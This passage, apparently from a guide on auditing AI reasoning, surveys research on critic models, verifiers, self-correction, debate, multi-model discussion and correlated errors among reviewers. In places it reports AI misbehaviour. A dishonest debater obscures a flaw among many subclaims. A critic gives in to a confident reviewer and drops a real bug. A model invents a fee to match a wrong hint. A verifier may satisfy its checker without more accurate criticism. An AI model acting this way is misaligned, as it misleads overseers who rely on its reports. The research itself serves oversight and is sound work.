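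The main advantage of process reward models is speed. Zhao and colleagues' Sci-PRM, for example, took less than a second per question. An auditor can use one to screen long solutions and then ask a slower critic to explain what is wrong with the lowest-scoring steps. This saves time but misses any false step that scored well.

### Training a model to write criticism

Developers can also train a model to write criticism that people find useful. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI did this by having models imitate criticism written by people, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). The main task was summarising one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

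People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in the summaries than people who worked alone. Some summaries contained flaws that the people who wrote them had planted to mislead readers, and assisted readers found these 50% more often too. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques and were generally better at criticising their own answers, although those answers were harder to fault.

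The researchers also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could name the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two was narrower in larger models. A critic may therefore recognise a bad answer but be unable to explain what is wrong with it, so it's worth asking for a yes-or-no verdict as well as a critique. If the critic judges an answer flawed but can't explain why, the answer can still go to another reviewer.

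Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to computer code. Its critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that read a programming question and an answer, quoted the faulty lines and commented on each. To create training data, contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this rule.

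In OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, the person who planted a bug in code then compared several critiques and could easily tell which had caught it. The researchers used these comparisons to train a second model to predict human ratings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model rated highly. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect that reviewers agreed less often about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

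CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers, who typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made unprompted. However, a person had already caught each of the unprompted bugs, which makes them easier for people on average. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well CriticGPT finds unprompted bugs that people overlook.

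In a further experiment, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a human reviewer had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second reviewers who saw "flawless" answers without a critique gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. CriticGPT evidently found some real errors that people had missed, but about three quarters of its reports did not substantially lower the rating.

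CriticGPT reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than ChatGPT, but still far more invented bugs than human reviewers did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. To control this tradeoff, the software generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest score, calculated as the predicted human rating plus a bonus for each quoted passage. Raising the bonus favours longer critiques, which increases recall and lowers precision.

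Human reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them. These human-AI teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. The experiment used short pieces of code, so it didn't test bugs spread across several files. ZDNET's *OpenAI proposes a second neural net to catch ChatGPT's code mistakes* also points out that OpenAI released neither the model nor its training data, so outsiders had little way to check the results.

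### Checking whether the criticism is sound

Instead of having people remove invented errors, developers can train a second model to do it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe such a system for mathematical proofs. A verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and gives the proof a score:

- 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous
- 0.5 if the logic is sound overall but the proof has minor errors or omits details
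- 0 if it has a fatal error or a critical gap

Mathematical experts scored a set of proofs, and the researchers first rewarded the verifier for matching those scores:

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

This reward doesn't depend on the list of problems. If a proof deserves 0, a verifier that scores it 0 gets the full reward even if the error the verifier describes doesn't exist.

To correct this, the researchers used experts' ratings of the verifier's criticism to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether each reported problem exists and whether the problems justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with an invented justification could receive no reward. The average rating of the verifier's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for proofs remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier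 produced those ratings, and the verifier had been trained to satisfy it, so part of the increase may come from criticism that scores better with the meta-verifier without being more accurate.

This second check matters most when a critic reads the same proof many times. In its most intensive search, DeepSeekMath-V2 checked each proof 64 times. If a critic reports a certain flaw in 5% of independent readings, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 64 readings will report it. But if the critic also reports a false flaw in 5% of its readings of a correct proof, 96% of correct proofs will receive at least one false criticism. A second check that rejects 95% of false flaws would reduce that share to about 15%.

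When Shao and colleagues labelled proofs automatically, they had the meta-verifier assess each critical reading several times and kept the reading only if most assessments supported its criticism. If they kept enough readings that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. A proof got full marks only if they kept no critical readings. They sent the remaining proofs to human experts or left them out.

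Checking a stated criticism is easier than finding one, but a meta-verifier that checks only reported flaws can't add one that the critic missed in every reading. It mainly improves precision, and recall still depends on the critic.

### Why models struggle to correct themselves

A model that could reliably criticise its own work could correct its answer before anyone else saw it, but studies of the models available in 2023 were discouraging. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), by Jie Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reported that models asked to review their own reasoning without outside help often changed right answers to wrong ones. Some earlier methods had seemed to work because the researchers used the known answer to decide when the model should stop revising.

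Tyen and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors and fixing them separately, and found that models were poor at locating the first mistake in a chain of thought but could often correct it when told where it was. In a 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues concluded that self-correction worked when the model had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running code, and that prompting a model for feedback on its own answer rarely helped on ordinary tasks. Samanta and colleagues' later finding that self-correction did more harm than good without an answer key is consistent with this conclusion.

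Since then, developers have trained reasoning models, which write long chains of thought and often check or redo a step. A phrase such as "Wait, I made a mistake" can mark a real correction, but in Phan and colleagues' experiment, the rate of correction varied widely between models and problem sets. Qwen3-4B corrected the planted error in its written reasoning in 42.7% of grade-school problems and 81.9% of competition problems. The DeepSeek-R1 models did so in fewer than 6% of the grade-school problems. In another 55% to 78% of those problems, their reasoning ended with a wrong answer, but the final response gave the right one without mentioning the error.

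Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction. It continued when they hid the question from the model, which suggests that the model wasn't simply ignoring its reasoning and solving the problem again. They also compared the model's internal activity in runs that recovered from an error with its activity in runs that had no errors. Adding the average difference to the model's activity made the model better at finding mistakes, and subtracting it made the model worse.

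The models rarely recovered from their own errors. When no errors were planted, at most 1.9% of all responses gave a right final answer after the reasoning had reached a wrong conclusion. That understates the recovery rate, because most of the reasoning was correct and needed no recovery. Among chains that ended with a wrong conclusion, the final response was right in 0% to 11% of cases, depending on the model and problem set, which is still far below the rate for planted errors.

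Part of the difference is probably because the researchers planted errors in problems of every difficulty, including many that the models normally solve, while natural errors occur mostly on problems the models find hard. A model may also be less likely to question its own mistake than an obviously wrong sum that someone else inserted.

Training can improve self-criticism on harder work. Shao and colleagues found that a generator asked to write and assess a proof in one response tended to call it correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. After they rewarded the generator for honest assessments as well as good proofs, its proofs improved over repeated rounds of self-criticism and revision. The system's own verifier scored those improvements, but human experts also graded the best proofs from the 64-check search. The proofs the experts considered fully correct had passed all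 64 checks, and the generator had itself identified the real problems in most of the others.

A reasoning chain with many self-corrections is not necessarily safer to trust. The model has already fixed the errors it could recognise, so the remaining errors are more likely to be ones a similar critic would also miss.

### Omissions are the hardest errors to notice

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) used 400 moral questions about images to measure how much harder missing premises are to notice than other errors. They started with sound explanations and planted a single error in most of them. To create an omission, they deleted a sentence that the conclusion depended on and smoothed over the gap. To create a contradiction, they reversed a claim. To create an invented detail, they added something that neither the image nor the text supported.

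In one study, 800 people each read one explanation and said whether its reasoning contained an error. They noticed 39% of omissions, 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details. They were less likely to report errors when the explanation used confident phrases such as "without doubt".

Six models that can read images, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also had difficulty catching omissions. Depending on the model, they caught 30% to 68% of omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions and 50% to 88% of invented details.

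Calling the critic repeatedly on the same explanation helped little. In a test with five calls per explanation, the critic caught 28% of omissions on an average call and 42% in at least one of the five. If every omission had been equally easy to spot and the calls had been independent, five calls would have caught 81%. The critic missed the other 58% of omissions on all five calls, so the problem is mainly bias.

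Changing the prompt was much more effective. Park and colleagues compared three versions:

| Instruction to the critic | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Invented details caught | False alarms on sound explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether there is a factual or logical error | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% |
| Look for three kinds of error, with definitions | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
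| Also check for a missing premise that the verdict needs | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

Defining the kinds of error in the prompt more than doubled the critic's recall of omissions without raising more false alarms. The extra instruction about missing premises led to many more false alarms and made the critic worse at finding the other kinds of error. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 explanations, of which 200 omit a necessary premise and the rest are sound. With the definitions alone, the critic would catch 158 omissions and raise 160 false alarms, for a precision of 50%. With the extra instruction, it would catch 22 more omissions but raise 240 more false alarms, which lowers precision to 31%.

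An auditor could therefore use the prompt with definitions for the main review, run the prompt that encourages more suspicion separately on important conclusions, and check whatever the second prompt flags. The rates may be different in mathematics or science, since people can disagree more about which premises a moral argument needs. People also often leave obvious premises unstated, so some of the deleted sentences may not have seemed missing.

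### The missing condition in step 5

The electricity example still contains an omission of this kind. After the auditor corrects steps 2 to 4, step 5 reads "Data-centre electricity use in 2030 will be 1,057 TWh." A calculator confirms that 2025's unrounded growth rate gives this figure, since 485 × (485 ÷ 415)⁵ = 1,057. No source can confirm how much electricity data centres will use in 2030. A search would find the IEA's projection of 950 TWh, but a different forecast doesn't show what is wrong with the reasoning.

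A critic can find the error by comparing step 5 with the question and step 4. The question is what will happen "if 2025's growth continues", and step 4 is based on that assumption. Step 5 leaves it out and presents the result as a plain forecast. A useful criticism would be: "Step 5 needs the condition that growth continues at 2025's rate. At a slower rate, such as 14% a year, the total would be lower." A second checker can confirm this by looking for the condition in step 5 and repeating the calculation with the lower rate.

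This omission would probably score 0.5 on DeepSeekMath-V2's scale, because the argument is otherwise sound and anyone who has just read the question could supply the condition. But a reader who sees only the last line might quote it as a prediction. The corrected step 5 is "If data-centre electricity use keeps growing at 2025's rate of 16.9% a year, it will reach about 1,060 TWh in 2030."

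## Letting models answer each other's criticism

Critics make mistakes, and an auditor who acts on every criticism will sometimes replace a correct step with a wrong one. In the corrected example, electricity use rises from 415 TWh in 2024 to 485 TWh in 2025. A critic might object that this is growth of 14.4%, not 16.9%, because 70 ÷ 485 = 0.144. The objection looks plausible, since the IEA's projection is also about 14% a year. If the generator can reply, it can point out that the critic divided by the 2025 total instead of the 2024 total, and that 70 ÷ 415 = 0.169.

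An exchange can also prevent a correct criticism from being dropped. If the generator dismisses the criticism that step 5 is missing a condition because the question already states it, the critic can reply that some readers will see only step 5. But either model can also persuade the other to abandon a correct position. An exchange is worthwhile only if it fixes more errors than it introduces and the same computing power would not be more useful elsewhere.

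### A critic for the reviewer

Qiu and Gill have two models argue over a review of computer code before anyone changes the code. Their method, which Qiu and Gill (2026) describe in *Adversarial Review*, works as follows:

1. A main model writes the code.
2. A reviewer looks for bugs and either approves the code or asks for changes.
3. A critic reads the code and the review, and judges whether each reported bug is real and whether the reviewer missed any.
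4. The reviewer responds, and the two continue until they agree or reach five rounds. The code stays the same throughout.
5. The main model edits the code, and the new version goes back to step 2. The process ends when the reviewer and critic agree at once that a version has no flaws.

Qiu and Gill compared this with simpler methods and with MARS, in which three reviewers work without seeing one another's reviews and a meta-reviewer then weighs the evidence in all three. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role.

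| Method | Programming problems solved (of 105) | Match with human reviews, F1 (100 code changes) | Real software issues fixed (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no review | 77% | Not tested | 71.6% |
| Model reviews its own code | 77% | Not tested | Not tested |
| One reviewer | 77% | 0.495 | Not tested |
| Two separate reviewers | 75% | 0.503 | Not tested |
| MARS | 82% | 0.501 | 72.6% |
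| Adversarial Review | 87% | 0.457 | 75.2% |
| Adversarial Review with an evidence rule | Not tested | 0.533 | Not tested |

Adversarial Review did best at writing code, but it solved about five more programming problems than MARS, a difference that could be chance. On the 500 software issues, it fixed 18 more than a single attempt did and used about 4.5 times as many tokens.

The original version did worst at reviewing code. In one case, the reviewer approved a code change and the critic pointed out a real bug, which Qiu and Gill confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied confidently without quoting any code, the critic gave in, and the final review left out the bug. MARS caught the same bug. In another case, the critic accepted all of the reviewer's doubtful complaints and added one of its own. The judge, a GPT-5.2 model that compared the comments with those of human reviewers, classed three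 of the five resulting comments as fabricated.

Qiu and Gill responded by changing the prompts. The critic now had to choose one of three verdicts:

- agree with the review
- disagree and quote code that contradicts a reported bug
- record a concern that it cannot support with code

If the critic records a concern, the reviewer has to quote code that either confirms the bug or refutes it, and drop the complaint if the code refutes it. This rule raised F1 from 0.457 to 0.533, the best score of any method. But Qiu and Gill wrote the rule after studying failures on this benchmark and tested it on the same 100 code changes, so the gain may be smaller on new code. The score also doesn't show how often the critic still gave in.

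The exchange helped with one of the software issues and hurt with another. In the first, clearing a plot erased the settings that hid some of its labels. The single attempt and MARS both tried to restore the settings afterwards. The reviewer in Adversarial Review made the same mistake, but the critic caught it, and the main model stopped the program from erasing the settings at all. Only that repair passed the tests. The second issue was a request for one new option. The reviewer speculated about a different use of the code, and the critic didn't object that this was outside the request. The main model then made extra changes that failed the tests, although a single attempt without review had passed.

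### Debate before a judge

In a two-sided debate, two equally capable models defend opposite answers and respond to each other's arguments. A person or a weaker model picks the winner, so the debaters don't have to agree. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A debater with a false answer faces an opponent able to expose its errors, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

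Debate can also narrow a large question to a small one. If one model's answer to the electricity question is 1,057 TWh and the other's is 751 TWh, the debate can trace the difference to whether data centres used 485 or 458 TWh in 2025. The judge can then check that figure on the IEA's page without following the rest of the calculation.

Debate fails if the dishonest debater can hide the flaw in its argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how one model can break an easy question into many hard subclaims, so that its opponent can't find the false one even if it knows that one exists. The paper proposes a debate in which one model, the prover, breaks the question into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only assigns each a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that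 subclaim.

The estimator can therefore rate an argument as doubtful without locating the flaw. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten independent subclaims all being true, and the estimator gives each a probability of 90%. The chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

The paper proves that an honest estimator can win against any incorrect argument by a dishonest prover. Proving that an honest prover can win requires a further assumption, called stability, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarises the result as showing that, under this assumption, honest debaters can win with about as much computing power as dishonest ones. These mathematical guarantees are about idealised debaters, and a real model may fail to make the winning argument.

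Experiments on debate between language models gave mixed results in 2024. Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see, and debates between stronger models helped weaker judges choose the right answer. Kenton and colleagues found that when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly. Some of the benefit in the first experiment may therefore have come from debaters quoting the hidden text.

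An audit usually resembles the second experiment, since the judge can read the whole chain of thought. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this situation with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer, and a critic (the same model in a separate role) agreed or disagreed with it. Both argued their positions, and then a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. For comparison, the proposer also defended its answer without a critic.

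Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge. It raised macro-F1, here the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 percentage points. Judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. In the other two pairings, which used less capable models, the critic made no measurable difference. The critics in those pairings were no better than the judges at recognising wrong answers, and the judges did much less of their own checking once a critic was added. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an auditor can test in advance whether the critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge does, and whether the judge keeps checking answers when a critic is present.

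The same experiments suggest that letting the models reply to each other adds little. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds and showed the judge only the answer and the critic's opening argument, performance did not measurably change. Almost all the benefit came from having a second model criticise the answer.

People may gain more from debate than weaker models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, then chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, the share did not improve. The result favours debate, but people were still unreliable judges, since guessing would give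 50%.

Among the model judges in the same study, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Both models started with far more right answers than the people did, which left fewer wrong answers for debate to correct and more right answers that could become wrong.

### Group discussion or a plain vote

Du and colleagues introduced a popular form of group discussion in 2023. Several models answer a question independently, then each reads the others' answers and reasoning and keeps or changes its own. After a fixed number of rounds, the most common answer becomes the group's answer. Such groups often beat a single model, but so does a majority vote without discussion, so a fair test compares discussion with that vote.

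In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared the two using five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions. The table gives average accuracy when every copy can read all the others:

| Model | One answer | Vote of five, no discussion | Two rounds of discussion | Three rounds | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

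The vote scored higher and needed far less text from the models. But Qwen's gap comes entirely from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of discussion scored 76%. On the other six sets, Qwen averaged 73.2% with the vote and 73.4% with the discussion. For Llama, the vote still scored higher when arithmetic was excluded.

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model of how beliefs change. Suppose a copy's initial belief counts as ten votes, six of them for the right answer, so its belief in that answer is 60%. It then reads five answers from copies with the same belief. On average, three of the five are right, which brings its total to nine votes out of 15, still 60%. Individual discussions move the belief up or down, but the expected belief doesn't change:

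expected belief after a round = belief before the round

A quantity that behaves this way is called a martingale. The result depends on the assumption that the copies count answers without weighing the reasons for them. Discussion can improve accuracy if correct arguments are more persuasive than incorrect ones.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) provides some evidence that discussion corrects more answers than it spoils. In discussions with 23 open models, 7.6% of the models' answers changed from wrong to right, while 4.0% changed from right to wrong. But discussion was no better than voting when both methods used nine responses. Three copies discussing for three rounds averaged 84.4% on four sets of questions, compared with 84.8% for a vote over nine separate answers and 80.4% for a single answer. Some of the helpful changes may have come from copies joining a majority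 that was already right, which wouldn't change the outcome of a vote. The discussion also used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote, because every copy had to reread the others' responses.

Even teams of three different models scored about one percentage point lower after discussion than a vote over the same number of answers from the same models. When models wrote biographies, 55.6% of the claims that judges could check were correct after discussion, compared with 64.6% when the models wrote separately.

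Technical limits can make discussion look worse than it is. A long transcript can fill the space a model has for reading and writing, and the model then returns an empty answer. This put discussion 1.84 percentage points behind voting in one of Ferreira and colleagues' comparisons. The gap shrank to 0.06 points after they gave the affected models more space.

Discussion sometimes beats voting when both use the same amount of compute. In *MADIAVE* (2025), GPT-4o had to infer product attributes that the product information didn't state. Two copies discussing for five rounds were right 87.9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a vote over ten separate answers. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also found that discussion was slightly better on average among open models, though many gains and losses cancelled out. An auditor with a limited budget should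 start with a vote and try discussion only where a test on similar questions shows a benefit.

### When models agree for the wrong reason

The critic that dropped a real bug is an example of false agreement, which comes from deference or shared error rather than evidence. It can mislead an auditor because two agreeing models look like two independent confirmations. Carro and colleagues saw a similar pattern when panels of similar judges discussed a debate. Judges in the minority gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong, even when the correct judges had started out more confident. In panels of more varied judges, those in the minority gave way more often when they were wrong.

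*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) studies how models respond when an auditor criticises their reasoning. The auditor, another language model, has no answer key and checks only whether the steps support the conclusion. The audited model then revises its answer. The tests used grade-school mathematics problems that came with a wrong hint, and cause-and-effect questions that contained a trap, such as a hidden factor that explains a correlation. Most of the models were from 2024 or earlier.

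According to the paper, models abandoned correct answers in 30.1% of cases on the causal questions and 2.1% on the mathematics problems. The mathematics figure matches the published counts, which show 120 of 5,666 correct answers abandoned. But the 30.1% figure doesn't appear in any of the tables. The table that covers all five models on the causal questions gives 19.3% under polite criticism and 28.8% under authoritative criticism, or 24% overall. The overall rate is still about 11 times the rate for mathematics.

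The models' uncertainty, rather than the type of question, may explain this gap. Before the audit, they answered 33% to 52% of the causal questions correctly, compared with 84% to 95% of the mathematics problems. A model is likely to change its answer more readily when it is unsure, whatever the subject. The causal figures also depend on which model graded the answers. When GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-4o as the grader, the share of correct answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned rose from 17.1% to 33.3%, although Claude's responses were the same.

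Only GPT-3.5 was clearly harmed by authoritative wording without any benefit. On the causal questions, it abandoned 14.8 percentage points more of its correct answers than it did with polite wording, and corrected no more of its wrong ones. Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned more correct answers but also corrected more wrong ones, and GPT-4o hardly changed. Across all five models, 100 correct answers were abandoned and 154 wrong ones corrected with polite wording, compared with 149 and 188 with authoritative wording. Both styles therefore improved accuracy overall, with a net gain of 54 correct answers for polite wording and 39 for authoritative wording.

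On mathematics, the result was the opposite. Models abandoned 88 correct answers after polite audits and only 32 after authoritative ones, while corrections were about equal, at 49 and 46. In one problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that a buyer's total cost was $9,500 over budget. The polite auditor asked whether the hint of $11,403 meant that the model had missed a setup fee, and the model invented a fee to reach that number.

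Besides being polite, that auditor repeated the wrong hint and suggested an excuse for it. In another example, the authoritative auditor told the model to check its answer without relying on hints. The mathematics results therefore don't isolate the effect of tone. They are also inconsistent. The reported accuracy scores imply that authoritative audits corrected about 124 more answers than they made wrong, but the counts of changed answers give a difference of only 14.

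An auditor that checks only whether the steps support the conclusion will miss a consistent argument built on a false premise. Chang and Geng found 51 causal questions that all five models still got wrong after every type of audit. Discussion among models has the same weakness when they all share an error, as they did in Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests on estimation questions.

### Reducing false agreement

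Requiring evidence has the most direct support, from Qiu and Gill's revised prompts. It also fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that critics helped when judges checked their claims instead of accepting them. In an audit, neither side should be able to end a dispute by sounding confident. If a critic withdraws an objection, the record should show the calculation, source or counterexample that answered it. If nothing in the record answers the objection, it should stay open until a tool or a person settles it.

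**Hiding earlier verdicts** stops reviewers from copying one another, but there is little evidence that it improves audits. MARS hides its reviewers' verdicts from one another and solved more programming problems than two separate reviewers did. Those two reviewers also worked independently, so MARS's advantage must come from something else, such as its extra reviewer, its meta-reviewer or its additional round of revision. The two methods scored almost the same at matching human reviews. Still, collecting each model's first verdict before it sees the others takes no extra effort, and it lets the auditor see later which models changed their verdicts.

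**Fixing the number of rounds** limits how much compute the exchange uses and how long models can press each other to agree. In Ferreira and colleagues' test with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange, then stayed flat through the fifth round. In Choi and colleagues' results, accuracy fell as discussions got longer. One exchange is therefore a reasonable default, with a second only when there is new evidence. None of these studies tested whether limiting rounds reduces false agreement.

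Chang and Geng also propose an automatic warning for discussions in which models cite sources. It compares the sets of evidence that two models cite:

overlap = pieces of evidence that both cite ÷ pieces of evidence that either cites

The warning flags agreement as deference when the models' answers move closer together while the overlap falls. For example, two models might start by citing the same two IEA pages, an overlap of 1. If one then adopts the other's answer and cites only an unrelated page instead, the overlap falls to 0. But the overlap also falls when models find separate sources that support the same answer, which is a good reason to agree. The experiments in *RAudit* had a single model revise its own answer, so they didn't test the warning on a discussion. An auditor could use the warning to choose which agreements to read, but not to reject an answer automatically.

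## Choosing different reviewers and combining their verdicts

Keeping reviewers apart stops them from deferring to each other, but they can still miss the same error independently. If they often do, a second approval adds little evidence that the answer is correct. An auditor therefore needs reviewers that miss different errors, and a realistic estimate of how reliable an answer is when all of them approve it.

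### The same model or a different one

The simplest way to review an answer is to ask the generator to check it in the same conversation. A fresh session of the same model reads the answer without the conversation that led to it, and a different model also has different training. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared these options on ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean. Each text contained five planted errors, 150 in total, and the experiment included 900 review sessions under ten conditions. The table shows six of the conditions. Except in the first two rows, the reviewer saw only the finished text.

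| Reviewer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 0.271 |
| Claude, asked a second time in the same conversation | 22.7% | 21.0% | 0.217 |
| Claude, fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 0.286 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% | 0.270 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% | 0.290 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% | 0.321 |

Precision is low partly because Song counted every comment that didn't match a planted error as a false alarm, even if it pointed out a real flaw. Starting a fresh session made little difference. Its F1 score was significantly higher than the score for asking Claude a second time, but not significantly different from any other.

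Using a different model helped more when Song combined two reviews. One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer found only two more errors.

GPT-5.4 may be the better reviewer, though. On the 29 texts for which no review failed, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the mixed pair did better than two Claude reviews because its models were different or because GPT-5.4 was more capable.

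Song also warns that the records of the Claude reviews contain no raw model output, so nobody can check them against what the model wrote. Song excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files, and describes the remaining Claude records as unverified. GPT-5.4 ran in a coding tool that could read local files. Song has no record of which folder it was using, though none of GPT-5.4's comments mentioned the answer files.

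The size of the gap is uncertain too. The three fresh Claude runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison uses the best of them. Mixed pairs did better across all the runs, finding 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, while Claude pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%. The software that matched comments to errors looked for Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the best run were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found. When Song repeated the comparison on older public data, the mixed pair had no detectable advantage.

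The best reviewer may also depend on the material. On code, the fresh Claude session had an F1 of 0.407 and GPT-5.4 had 0.298, but on tutorials the Claude session had 0.245 and GPT-5.4 had 0.407. Song did not test whether these differences were significant.

### Why a model approves its own errors

Song's errors were planted, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model overlooks mistakes it made unprompted. A model might miss such a mistake because it doesn't know better, or because it doesn't think to check. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the model's own unfinished answer or in the user's message, and measuring how often the model still reached the right answer:

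drop = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer ÷ accuracy with it in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of the errors when they come from the user and 28% when they appear to be its own, the drop is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The drop averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average drop by 89.3%. These models could therefore catch many of the errors once something prompted them to look, so the drop, which Tsui calls a blind spot, differs from a verifier's true blind spots, which are errors it almost never catches.

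A fresh session helps much less with natural errors than these results suggest, even though the model no longer treats the answer as its own. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. For the rest, they may not have known the right answer.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, found a similar problem with questions about medical images. Six open models checked answers in fresh sessions, without being told which model had written them. On average they accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. Every model was also more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high after adjusting for how lenient each model was in general. At these ratios, a model that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept 70%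 to 90% of its own.

Having the model solve the problem again without seeing its earlier answer didn't fix this, because it repeated the error or gave a compatible answer in 79.0% of cases. Jin and colleagues got better results by narrowing the question. For example, if the original answer places a shadow in the left lung and a second attempt places it in the right, a fresh session is given only the image and the question of which side the shadow is on. The model keeps its approval only if this observation supports the original answer. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 39.5%, but the verifier's accuracy, averaged over right and wrong answers, was still only 61.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

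In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues ran a larger comparison of self-review and review by other models, using 37 open models and nine sets of questions. Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checks by models in the same family, and most from checks by models in other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from other families.

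Reasoning models may gain little from checking their own answers because they already do so while answering. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

### Different models can share errors

Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the other, with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came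 from different companies.

Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of that last result. If a key is wrong, models that choose the right option count as sharing an error, and these false errors make up a larger share of the total for models that make few real errors. The leaderboards also tested final answers, not the ability to find faulty steps. But shared errors clearly affect grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key, less accurate models scored too high because the errors they shared with that model counted as correct.

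A majority verdict can be wrong both when models vote on answers and when they judge them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that a third of the wrong answers to MATH500 problems were accepted by at least six of eight model judges.

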